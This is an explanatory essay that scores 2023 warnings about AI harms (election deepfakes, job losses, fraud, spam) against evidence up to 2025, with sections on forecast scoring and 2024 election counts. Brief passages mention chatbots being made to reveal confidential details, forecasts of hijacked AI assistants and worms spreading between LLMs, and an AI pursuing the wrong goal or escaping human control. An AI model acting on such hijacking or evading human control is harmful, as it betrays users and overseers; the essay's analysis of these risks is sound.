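# How the 2023 warnings about near-term AI harm turned out: elections, jobs, fraud and spam

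## Who warned of what in 2023?

Generative AI became a mass-market product in the winter of 2022–23. Through the following year, researchers, company heads, officials and campaigners publicly warned of the harm it would soon do, including elections full of AI-generated lies, mass unemployment, fraud with cloned voices, a web clogged with junk text and, in some cases, human extinction. Others answered that much of this was hype, or that the real damage was of other kinds and had already begun. Many of the claims concerned the next two or three years, so evidence up to 31 December 2025 is enough to judge a good number of them, and events in 2026 give a later check.

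### The technology

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Most of the AI that people had met before 2022 sorted existing material, for example by filtering junk mail, matching faces or picking the next post in a feed. With a generative system, the user types a description in ordinary language and gets back an essay, a picture or a voice recording, usually within seconds and for almost nothing. That fall in cost lies behind nearly every near-term warning of 2023, because propaganda, scam letters, filler articles and much office work had always taken people's time, and it now seemed that they might no longer do so.

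A large language model (LLM) is a generative system trained on text to write and answer in ordinary language. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, outlined the method in a June 2023 interview with The Hub. Developers first train the system on a huge body of writing to predict the next word. Then they fine-tune it, training it further until it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. To write a reply, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Because a false sentence that resembles the training text can score as well as a true one, chatbots sometimes invent facts and sources in fluent prose.

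A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 by playing a short speech in what sounded like his own voice, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then asked the room to imagine the same voice endorsing Ukraine's surrender. Cheap fakes are misleading media that people make without AI, for instance by slowing down or mislabelling real footage, so they are not evidence for a warning about AI, however many people they fool. Once convincing deepfakes exist, a guilty person can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake, a problem known as the liar's dividend. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology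 at New York University who testified that day, said he had heard from a lawyer that defendants were already trying this.

### From ChatGPT to the Munk Debate

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It had a million users within about five days, according to Fortune (2023). Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* that it had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Analysts at the bank UBS based that estimate on outside traffic data, so the exact number is uncertain. The growth was clearly fast, though, and it explains much of the tone of the warnings that followed. Senator Josh Hawley remarked at the May hearing that nobody could have held it a year earlier, because the public was not yet aware of the technology.

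The first major warning came in March, in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The institute is a campaigning organisation that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found (Fortune, 2023). More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the count later reached 31,810. The early lists were unreliable because the text leaked before its release date and pranksters added names.

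Two questions from the letter were quoted around the world: "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" and "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" Both presuppose that these outcomes are possible, but neither gives a date, size or probability, so calling them failed predictions attributes to the signatories a claim they did not make. The letter does contain one unqualified forecast, also undated. In a list of policy proposals near the end, the institute asks for institutions able to cope with "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause".

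Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied almost at once in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their post, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, became the standard statement of the opposing case. They agreed with the signatories that misinformation, labour and safety were the right concerns, but argued that the letter focused on a speculative harm in each area and left out a real one.

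On misinformation, they considered disinformation campaigns a speculative harm. They said the difficult part had always been getting people to see false content, not writing it. Open-source models good enough to write propaganda had been available for some time, and nobody had made prominent use of them. They thought the real harm came from people who meant no ill but relied on AI carelessly. Their example was CNET, a technology news site that used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

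On work, they dismissed the prediction that AI would end all jobs as an inference from GPT-4's exam results, which they considered weak evidence of its usefulness in a workplace. They worried that power was moving from workers to a few companies. Image generators had been built on artists' work without payment or credit, and the people who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour.

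The third pair contrasted the risk of extinction with security vulnerabilities. Users had already got nearly every chatbot on the market to reveal confidential details. Narayanan and Kapoor expected more serious problems once companies connected LLMs to email, files and other software, such as hijacked personal assistants, leaked data and perhaps worms that spread from one LLM to the next. None of these problems required a more capable model than those of March 2023.

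The reply is sharper than the letter, but less of it concerns existing harm than its headings suggest. CNET's errors and the filter workers' wages were facts, but the hijacked assistants and the worms were forecasts that need checking. The argument about propaganda also relied on a short record, since ChatGPT had been public for only four months. By answering the phrase "all the jobs", the two authors addressed the most extreme version of the labour worry and left open whether AI might remove a smaller but still painful share of jobs.

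They also objected to the remedy, arguing that a pause on new models would not affect those already in use and that containment was unsuited to software that could run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred ordinary product-safety and consumer-protection rules, tailored to each application. Future of Life Institute staff defended themselves in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to labour among the harms that also concerned them, and denied that anyone had to choose between these and other risks. The letter's notes and the critics' reply both refer to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper on the risks of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others.

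Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at Blumenthal's hearing in May. He asked Congress to consider licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. Senator Richard Durbin found the request historic, since companies do not usually come to the Senate and plead for regulation. Altman was nervous about elections but mostly cheerful about jobs. Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus then said that jobs were surely not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not named the real one. When pressed, Altman said only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" in many different ways, which left unclear whether he was warning about unemployment,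 propaganda or human extinction.

Altman supported regulation in 2023, but two years later he was among the executives urging senators to take a hands-off approach, Tech Policy Press reported. Many critics in 2023 suspected that alarm about future AI systems was partly a way of advertising current ones. Altman's shift fits that suspicion, but a changed political climate would explain it just as well.

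Two weeks after the hearing, on 30 May, Altman signed a much starker warning, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, also signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The centre, a non-profit, kept the text short so that people who disagreed on other questions could sign. As a result, the statement gives no mechanism or timescale, and nothing that happened by the end of 2025 could show it to be right or wrong.

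Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a rogue AI, but denied that this made it a global priority, because priorities should be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they should be shutting down their data centres. If the signatories thought the danger needed a further scientific breakthrough, then inequality, lost freedoms and the growing power of the AI companies should come first. This is a good argument against focusing on extinction to the exclusion of everything else. It is a weaker reason to wait, because preparation can take decades, as Bengio replied whenever the point came up.

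At the Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, held in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Tegmark and Bengio argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. In his pre-debate interview, Tegmark described three routes to disaster: an AI pursuing the wrong goal, a malicious person using an obedient AI, and competition in which firms and armies that keep humans in charge lose to those that do not. LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, a dangerous machine that engineers made safe through patient work, and thought it pointless to demand safety for a design nobody had yet invented. Mitchell saw no evidence that the systems had desires or agency, and she trusted institutions to be resilient.

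The opponents won because Munk debates go to the side that gains votes, and support for the motion fell from 67 to 64 per cent. But von Wendt (2023) noted in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system failed on the night and the organisers collected the final votes by email. The number of people who replied is unknown. A three-point shift under those conditions could easily be noise, and nearly two-thirds of those who voted still accepted the motion.

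### Four camps, and the people who stood in two

Four positions recur in these arguments. Extinction-risk warners feared above all that humans would lose control of AI or die out because of it. Present-harm critics said that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Misuse warners forecast a near-term surge of AI-made disinformation, fraud or spam. Misuse sceptics held that making such content cheaper to produce would change little.

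Many people held more than one of these positions, and Bengio is the clearest example. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future* describes his conversation with Harari, a historian, at a Montreal conference a week before the extinction statement. Bengio warned there that future systems could get out of control, and also that tools built on LLMs could be used for propaganda and for "personalized trolls" that persuade people to vote a certain way. LeCun, who knew Bengio well, thought he was more worried about immediate threats than about a machine takeover. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks in the press release about extinction.

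Narayanan and Kapoor held both of the other two positions: they were present-harm critics and, on disinformation, misuse sceptics. Yet Narayanan also joined Lazar and Howard in arguing that a "rogue human" with AI's help would do damage long before a rogue AI could. The two claims are compatible, because one is about propaganda and the other compares rogue humans with rogue AI, but they show that calling someone a "sceptic" is unclear without saying what they doubt.

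Marcus fits the usual picture least. He was known for doubting the abilities of contemporary AI, told the senators that the systems were unreliable, and guessed that human-level AI might be fifty years away. Yet he also made some of the year's least hedged forecasts of misuse, including that outsiders would use the technology to affect American elections. Mitchell rejected the claim that AI was an existential threat but granted that it could magnify disinformation in an already polarised society. LeCun doubted both dangers, arguing that well-meaning people were more numerous and better funded, and would have stronger AI.

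Dividing people into "doomers" and "sceptics" is therefore too simple. It merges the question of how dangerous future systems might become with the question of how much harm people would do with the systems they already had, and a person's answer to one was a poor guide to their answer to the other. An election without a decisive deepfake counts against Marcus's kind of warning and in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about distribution, but it has very little bearing on whether Hinton was right to sign a statement about extinction.

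There is enough evidence to check four of the near-term warnings. The first was that AI-made disinformation would flood election campaigns and mislead voters. The second was that large numbers of people would lose their jobs as employers used AI to do their work. The third was that fraud would surge as criminals gained access to cloned voices and flawless scam messages. The fourth was that machine-written text would fill the web and people's inboxes until it was hard to find anything else.

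## How can a vague warning be scored fairly?

None of those four warnings is precise enough to check as it stands. "AI will flood elections with lies", a fair paraphrase of much that people said in 2023, gives no country, date or amount. After a year of elections, one reader could cite thousands of AI-made posts as proof that the warning was right, while another cited the election results to call it wrong, and both could have their facts right. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), the writer Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing expert predictions, suggested that advocates on each side of a dispute should specify beforehand what they expect to happen, what evidence would settle it and when they would admit to being wrong. The pause letter and the extinction statement specify none of this, so someone else has to set the rules, preferably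 before looking at the results.

### One warning, three claims

To be scored, a claim must specify an outcome, a quantity, a date and a comparison with what would have happened without AI. The comparison is the easiest part to forget. Politicians and their supporters lied long before 2022, so a count of lies in 2024 means little without an estimate of how many they would have told anyway.

It also matters what one counts. Volume is how much content or activity there is, reach is how many people meet it, and effect is what it changes. With thresholds invented for illustration, the election warning splits into three claims about a particular country in 2024:

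- Volume: at least a quarter of the false election stories that fact-checkers examine involve AI-made material, and the total exceeds what earlier campaigns would lead one to expect.
- Reach: before polling day, at least one voter in ten meets an AI-made falsehood about the election, beyond those who would have met a cheap fake making the same point.
- Effect: AI-made falsehoods shift the result by at least one percentage point, compared with the same campaign without them.

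A claim about volume, reach or effect can be true while another is false. A network of fake accounts could post a million articles that almost nobody opens, which is high volume but tiny reach. A cloned voice played on the evening news would reach many people with only one fake. If millions of people watched a fake that confirmed what they already thought, then voted as they had intended, the claim about reach would be true but the claim about effect would be false. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that distribution was the hard part is about reach, so even a large count of fakes doesn't refute it.

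Volume is the easiest of the three to measure but matters least. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) discuss this trade-off between rigour and relevance in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They propose covering a vague long-run scenario with a cluster of short-run questions, each linked to the scenario in its own way and overlapping little with the others. One of their example scenarios is AI causing major dislocation in white-collar work by about 2040, for which experts in 2015 had nominated three early signs. They concede that choosing such signs remains a matter of judgement. Choosing thresholds also takes judgement, and a campaigner could fairly object that "flood" never meant "a quarter".

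### What "could" commits a forecaster to

Vague probabilities cause as much trouble as vague outcomes. In 1961 President Kennedy asked his military chiefs about a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They put its chances at roughly 30 per cent but wrote that it had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy reportedly took that to mean better odds (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked people what "fair chance" meant, their answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent.

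"Could" and "may" are worse, because they rule nothing out. "AI could swing an election" is compatible with AI swinging ten elections or none, and someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent can say it as honestly as someone who puts it at 90. Such a warning may still be a useful reason to take care, but it can't be proved wrong, so whoever gave it earns no credit if the harm arrives.

Many published forecasts are more definite than "could" but give no number. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for scoring them. Several readers study a document and write down the probability that its wording implies, leaving aside their own opinion. Other people, who have not seen the document, research whether each event happened. The team tried this on 237 forecast events from 14 documents by two private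 intelligence publishers and the US intelligence agencies. Where two raters both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79 per cent of the time. One forecast was that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers took the text to imply 70, 30 and 50 per cent, and the two raters disagreed about whether the event had happened. If trained people differ on about one case in five, verdicts on the looser warnings of 2023 will be open to dispute too.

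### The Brier score

For forecasts that do carry a number there is a standard mark. Glenn Brier (1950), a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, introduced it for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

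Here *N* is the number of events, *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and anyone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. (Brier's original adds the gap for "no rain" to the gap for "rain", so it runs from 0 to 2.)

Suppose a warner gives some harm an 80 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 20 per cent. If the harm occurs, the warner scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the sceptic scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, where lower is better. If it does not occur, the scores are reversed. A single event cannot show how well calibrated either of them is, because calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the stated thing happens. Even when a perfectly calibrated person says 80 per cent, the event fails to happen one time in five.

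Now let the same two people give the same answers for five separate harms:

| Harms that occur, out of five | Warner (80% each) | Sceptic (20% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If three of the five harms occur, the warner scores better than the sceptic but would have scored better by answering 50 per cent every time. Five is also a small sample. Even if 80 per cent was exactly right for each harm, there is about a one-in-four chance that three or fewer would occur. That calculation treats the harms as independent, but a slowdown in AI would have made most of the harms forecast in 2023 less likely at once. For comparison, Mellers and colleagues report that Tetlock's team in the US intelligence agencies' forecasting tournaments studied over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

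The score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate or hedge. Someone who privately believes 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and worse scores of 0.25 by saying 50 per cent and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Ten real forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while repeating the actual frequency of rain, 30 per cent, each time would have scored 0.42.

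The simple rule for predicting AI harms is to assume that existing trends will continue, and it is hard to beat. Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from about 280 experts, and the average expert did slightly worse than simple extrapolation, according to Gardner and Tetlock. Getting several things wrong in 2023 was therefore normal for either camp. Some people attached probabilities to their claims about AI, and the formula can score those directly, but most public warnings lacked probabilities and have to be judged more roughly.

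### Where a verdict can go wrong

Counts of exposed deepfakes are minimum counts, because a fake that fools everybody is never counted. Software meant to detect AI-written text also makes errors. Problems also went unreported before 1 January 2000, when many people expected failures in computers that stored the year as two digits (the "Y2K bug"). According to an official US report quoted in *The Y2K scare* by the economist John Quiggin (2005), surveys found that over 70 per cent of companies had already had such glitches, and the public had heard of almost none. But those glitches stayed hidden largely because staff fixed them quickly. A harm big enough to matter to a whole country usually shows up in totals, such as fraud losses or employment, even if nobody can trace the individual cases.

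Totals are hard to attribute to AI, because a harm can rise while AI spreads without AI causing the rise. If fraud losses had grown by 10 per cent a year before ChatGPT and 12 per cent afterwards, only the extra two points could be attributed to AI, and a new payment app might explain those. Better evidence comes from cases traced to AI, or from comparing workers, voters or victims whom AI reached with similar people it did not reach.

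The choice of which claims to judge can decide the result in advance. Gardner and Tetlock point out that pundits make so many predictions that some are bound to be right and others ridiculous, so anyone can make a camp look prophetic or foolish by selecting only its hits or its misses. A fairer sample takes each camp's prominent and considered statements in their original wording, including the vague ones. Lehner and colleagues kept even hopelessly worded statements, because leaving them out would have arbitrarily raised or lowered the documents' scores. They also noted that forecasters tend to write about things they think likely and seldom list the dangers they have dismissed. The same is probably true of warnings about AI, so a camp's record should also include the harms it never mentioned, though these are harder to find.

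Hindsight distorts how people read old forecasts. Someone who wrote "a fair chance" will remember it as low if nothing happened and high if something did. Lehner and colleagues tested for this by comparing documents that readers interpreted years after the events with others they interpreted beforehand. They found that knowing the outcome had not made the older forecasts look more accurate. That is mildly reassuring, but the two groups of documents covered different years, and the readers were mostly professionals with experience of intelligence or policy work. People who took sides over AI in 2023 have more reason to misremember. The best protection is to decide what a claim meant from the words and context of the time before checking what happened.

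### Warnings that prevent the harm

The hardest warning to score is one that prevents the harm it predicts. If people hear that deepfakes will ruin an election, platforms and officials take precautions, and the election goes smoothly, the warning looks mistaken. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes a similar problem with prediction markets. If a market puts candidate A's chance of winning at 85 per cent, A's supporters may relax while B's rush to vote. If B then wins, nobody can tell from the record alone how much of the error was due to a bad forecast and how much was due to people reacting to it.

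After the Y2K date passed without serious trouble, "everyone claimed victory", as Quiggin put it in *Y2K*. Sceptics said there had never been much of a problem, and supporters of the repair programme, which may have cost up to US$500 billion worldwide, said they had fixed it. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argued that serious social disruption could have occurred if media hype had not spurred the late repairs.

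Quiggin got past this stalemate by looking at places and times where people had done little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians worked only on critical systems, yet Italy had no more trouble than anyone else. Small firms that had made no repairs reopened with few problems. Many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999, and nobody reported that a critical system had failed. Defenders of the programme replied that countries like Italy could borrow solutions from the Americans. Quiggin thought this was hard to reconcile with the claim that engineers had to check huge numbers of individual devices. He had been a public sceptic before 2000, so he was judging his own forecast, but chaos in Italy would have shown that he was wrong.

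The evidence favours the view that action prevented severe damage to the ozone layer. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) explain in *What would have happened to the ozone layer* that laboratory measurements, atmospheric observations and models all link ozone loss to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which governments agreed to phase out. When they simulated a world in which such chemicals kept increasing, they found very large ozone losses at every latitude. The simulated outcome can't be observed, but the mechanism is understood well enough that the absence of such losses is a poor argument against the original warning.

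If prevention kept AI from harming elections, there should be records of many blocked attempts, as well as damage in countries or on platforms that blocked nothing. Little damage in those unprotected places would suggest that the harm was not coming, at least not yet. This comparison is imperfect because a company that blocks its chatbot from imitating candidates may do so everywhere, including in countries with no rules. Models that anyone can download and run privately provide a better test.

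Forecasters could also give two probabilities, one with a precaution and one without, as Karger and colleagues recommend. A person might put the chance of harm at 60 per cent if platforms do nothing and 20 per cent if they label fakes, which implies that labels would lower the risk by 40 percentage points. Only the forecast whose condition is met can be tested, but if platforms did label fakes, a quiet election would no longer count against the 60 per cent forecast.

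### The verdicts and the two dates

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out by the scoring date | By 31 December 2025 the harm had arrived at roughly the stated size, with good evidence that AI caused it |
| Over-predicted | Clearly less harm had arrived by then than the claim stated |
| Under-predicted | Clearly more harm had arrived by then than the claim allowed for |
| Early | The harm was absent at the scoring date but present in 2026 |
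| Cannot be scored | The claim is too vague, its deadline is still to come, or the evidence cannot decide |

The same verdicts apply to reassurances. Someone who said that cheaper propaganda would change little under-predicted if it changed a lot. An unconditional warning that something "will" happen counts as over-predicted if it didn't happen, even if precautions were the reason, because a forecaster should allow for people reacting. The warning may still have done a great deal of good. If the author wrote "unless platforms act" and the platforms acted, the claim cannot be scored.

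The end of 2025 is a reasonable deadline for near-term claims. It is about two and a half years after the Senate hearing and the extinction statement, and it gives researchers a year to study the 2024 elections. A fixed date prevents people who gave warnings from repeatedly asking for more time, and sceptics from dismissing the warnings too soon.

A single cut-off would treat a harm that arrived three months late the same as one that never arrived, which is a poor rule for a technology that changes so fast. That is why there is a second check in 2026. It favours warnings over denials, because a predicted harm may still arrive given more time, but a denial that was wrong at the first check will almost never become right. "Early" is therefore a separate verdict rather than a weaker form of "borne out". Someone who predicted in 2023 that a harm would arrive in 2024, when it actually arrived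 in 2026, was right about the danger but wrong about the date, and that error would have hurt anyone who had planned around the date.

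## Did AI disinformation flood the elections of 2024?

The warning about elections was the first of the four to be tested. About 3.7 billion people in 72 countries had the chance to vote in 2024, according to *The Apocalypse That Wasn’t* (2024), an essay on security researcher Bruce Schneier's website. That year was also the first big election year since cheap image generators and voice cloning had reached the public.

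### The forecasts

In late March 2023, a fake image of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat spread worldwide, days after millions of people had seen fake images of Donald Trump being arrested. Zagni and Canetta (2023) treated the two incidents as a turning point in their article for the European Digital Media Observatory, *Generative AI marks the beginning of a new era for disinformation*. They wrote that AI could supply a "potentially endless" quantity of fake images. With chatbots, they worried less about the quantity of falsehoods than about people receiving them in private, one person at a time, where fact-checkers cannot see them.

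"I expect a tsunami of misinformation," Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press for an article about the coming US election. Fortune carried the article on 28 December 2023. Etzioni said he could not prove his prediction and hoped to be wrong. He had in mind fakes that might fool people days before the vote, for example by showing a candidate being rushed to hospital, a run on the banks or a bombing.

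In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. It added that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies" (quoted in Kapoor and Narayanan, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, 2024). In a large survey of AI researchers, 86 per cent were also significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information (cited in Simon and Altay, *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, 2025).

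Some of these statements are easier to check than others. Etzioni forecast a large volume of misinformation in a particular election, which people can check at least roughly. They can also check Marcus's forecast at the Senate hearing that outsiders would use AI to affect American elections. The Forum ranked false information of every kind, with or without AI, and hedged its claim about destabilised societies with "could". Altman said he was nervous about elections, which is not a prediction that anyone can test.

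### Why the sceptics expected little

In early 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, an LLM that it offered to researchers on request. A week later someone leaked it, and people could run a capable model without a company monitoring what they wrote. Many experts expected a surge in scams and disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor did not, and explained why in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), a March post in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology.

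They relied on the argument about distribution that they would repeat against the pause letter later that month. Lies already cost so little to produce, they argued, that a machine that wrote them for free would save a propagandist little money. They also knew of no documented malicious use of earlier open models outside a research study. Such use might have gone unnoticed, but they thought this unlikely because plenty of lazy or careless misuse had come to light, from students' homework to the machine-written submissions that overran a science-fiction magazine.

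They then said people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use stayed "conspicuously absent in the next few months". This test was fair but loose, because they didn't say how many reports would count. A colleague, Matt Salganik, also asked whether malicious users might be harder to catch than students. The reply was that software could detect machine-written text fairly well in bulk, even if it made mistakes on single items.

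By the end of 2024, Meta had caught covert influence networks using generative AI, so there were now reports of misuse. When Kapoor and Narayanan returned to LLaMA that year, they wrote that they had seen no evidence of "large-scale voter persuasion" by LLMs. This was a much easier test to pass than the one they had set in March 2023, because it was about whether LLMs had persuaded voters, while the earlier test was only about whether they had been used.

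In *Misinformation reloaded?*, published that October, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that more supply leads to more consumption only if misinformation is scarce or there is unmet demand for it. They thought neither was the case. False stories were free and plentiful, most went unnoticed, and a small group of very active users accounted for most of the consumption. Among countries with a similar supply of conspiracy theories, demand is greater where corruption is worse. Attention is also limited, so a thousand extra articles would compete for the same hours of reading.

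They also doubted that better quality or personalisation would make false content much more influential. Photoshop had let people fake convincing pictures for decades, and most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, where they would never see the higher-quality fakes. Reliable outlets could also use AI. Because people see far more reliable news than false news, AI would have to raise the appeal of falsehoods by 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable news for the net effect to favour falsehoods. Generative AI did nothing to improve the systems that deliver messages tailored to each voter, and earlier research had mostly found that such messages had small persuasive effects.

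This is a good argument about the average voter in a rich democracy with strong news media, and the three authors said most of their evidence came from such places. It is less reassuring about a close race, where the small partisan audience for false stories may decide the result by voting or staying home. Narayanan and Kapoor had also made an exception in the LLaMA post. They thought the biggest threat from LLMs was probably personalised conversation, which can persuade better than a single message sent to everyone. Researchers later tested this possibility in experiments.

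### What people counted

Kapoor and Narayanan checked their forecast against WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of its 78 entries. Some were satire, and others were chatbots that got election questions wrong. In 19 of the 22 campaigning cases, the apparent aim was to improve campaign material. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, typed his words and had a clone of his voice read them to voters. Of the other 39 entries, four were financial scams and 35 were political deception.

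For each deceptive case, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. One video that WIRED had listed as AI-made in fact starred a hired actor. So the fakes of 2024 didn't require AI, but the saving could still matter to someone who wanted many of them, since a thousand fakes at $300 each would cost $300,000.

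The News Literacy Project, an American education non-profit, catalogued viral falsehoods about the 2024 US presidential race. AI played a part in 6 per cent of 941 examples, according to its *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. The most common tactic, with 147 examples, was to assert something without evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan, citing the same project, report that cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-made content. In one cheap fake from that year, somebody slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In another, from India, an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, making him appear to predict his rival's victory.

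The figure people quote most readily comes from Meta. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Clegg (2024), then the company's president of global affairs, wrote that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of all fact-checked misinformation. Simon and Altay gathered counts by other researchers and fact-checkers, including the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

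| Election or platform | What the counters examined | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential race | 941 viral falsehoods (News Literacy Project) | 6% |
| Meta's platforms during major elections | All fact-checked misinformation (Clegg) | Under 1%, counting only political and social topics |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages (Simon and Altay) | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers reviewed (Simon and Altay) | 1.9% |
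| Work of one fact-checking organisation, Logically Facts | 1,695 fact-checks (Simon and Altay) | 1.35% |
| UK general election | Viral cases that the Turing Institute confirmed (Simon and Altay) | 16 cases |
| European Parliament and French elections | Viral cases that the Turing Institute identified (Simon and Altay) | 11 cases |

Meta's percentage understates AI's share of political misinformation, because Meta divided the AI misinformation about political and social topics by misinformation on all topics. Clegg gave no absolute numbers, and Meta had an interest in reporting good news about its own platforms.

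Raw totals depend on how widely people search. Six per cent of 941 is about 56 AI-related falsehoods in a single American race, yet WIRED listed only 78 uses of AI worldwide, and a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had 133 entries. The shares are a better guide, because a fact-checker who misses many AI fakes will miss many cheap fakes too, though perhaps not at the same rate. The shares come from different countries and were measured in different ways, and all of them are far below the quarter used above as an illustrative threshold for a flood.

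In November 2024, the Turing Institute reported "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the United States election than in elections earlier that year, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

### Slovakia and New Hampshire

The case closest to what Etzioni feared came in 2023, when fake audio of a liberal, pro-European candidate went viral two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election. In it, he seemed to discuss rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. Fortune reported that fact-checkers rushed to expose the fake, but people kept sharing it as real. Robert Fico, the pro-Russian candidate, won the election.

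Simon and Altay describe the recording's effect on the Slovak election as unclear, though its timing made it tempting to call this the first election swung by a deepfake. They think that divisions in Slovak society, distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling probably explain both Fico's victory and the recording's popularity. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the audio changed no votes. The recording came out only two days before the vote, which left hardly any time to measure whether it changed people's minds, and the question will probably stay open.

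The New Hampshire case is better documented. In January 2024, voters there received automated phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. Tuquero (2024) reported in *‘Not the AI election’*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that investigators traced the audio to a New Orleans street magician, who said that making it took 20 minutes and cost $1. A political consultant had hired him. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone calls, fined the consultant $6 million, and at the end of 2024 the consultant also faced 13 felony charges.

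Schneier on Security judged that the call doesn't appear to have made much difference to the vote. A voter had to believe that the president was personally phoning people to ask them to stay at home. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could also have made the call, since it was a fixed recording. Still, one man without special equipment had faked a president's voice for a dollar, which people warning about misuse had said would become possible. Tuquero notes that the episode stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

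### Why many creators let the AI show

Many people who made political media with AI did not try to hide it, which is odd if fakes were so cheap to make. To find out why, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India for *Generative Propaganda* (2025). In Taiwan, around the January election, they spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others who fight disinformation. In India, in June, they also spoke to people who make online content, including influencers, advertisers and political consultants.

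Daepp and colleagues sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the maker hid the use of AI and whether the portrayal flattered or attacked its subject. Many of the Indian examples were openly artificial praise, such as a video of the prime minister as a dancing rapper. Others were open mockery, or candidates' speeches dubbed into other languages at their own request. The researchers used the word "deepfake" only for attacks that hid the use of AI, which were a small share of the portrayals.

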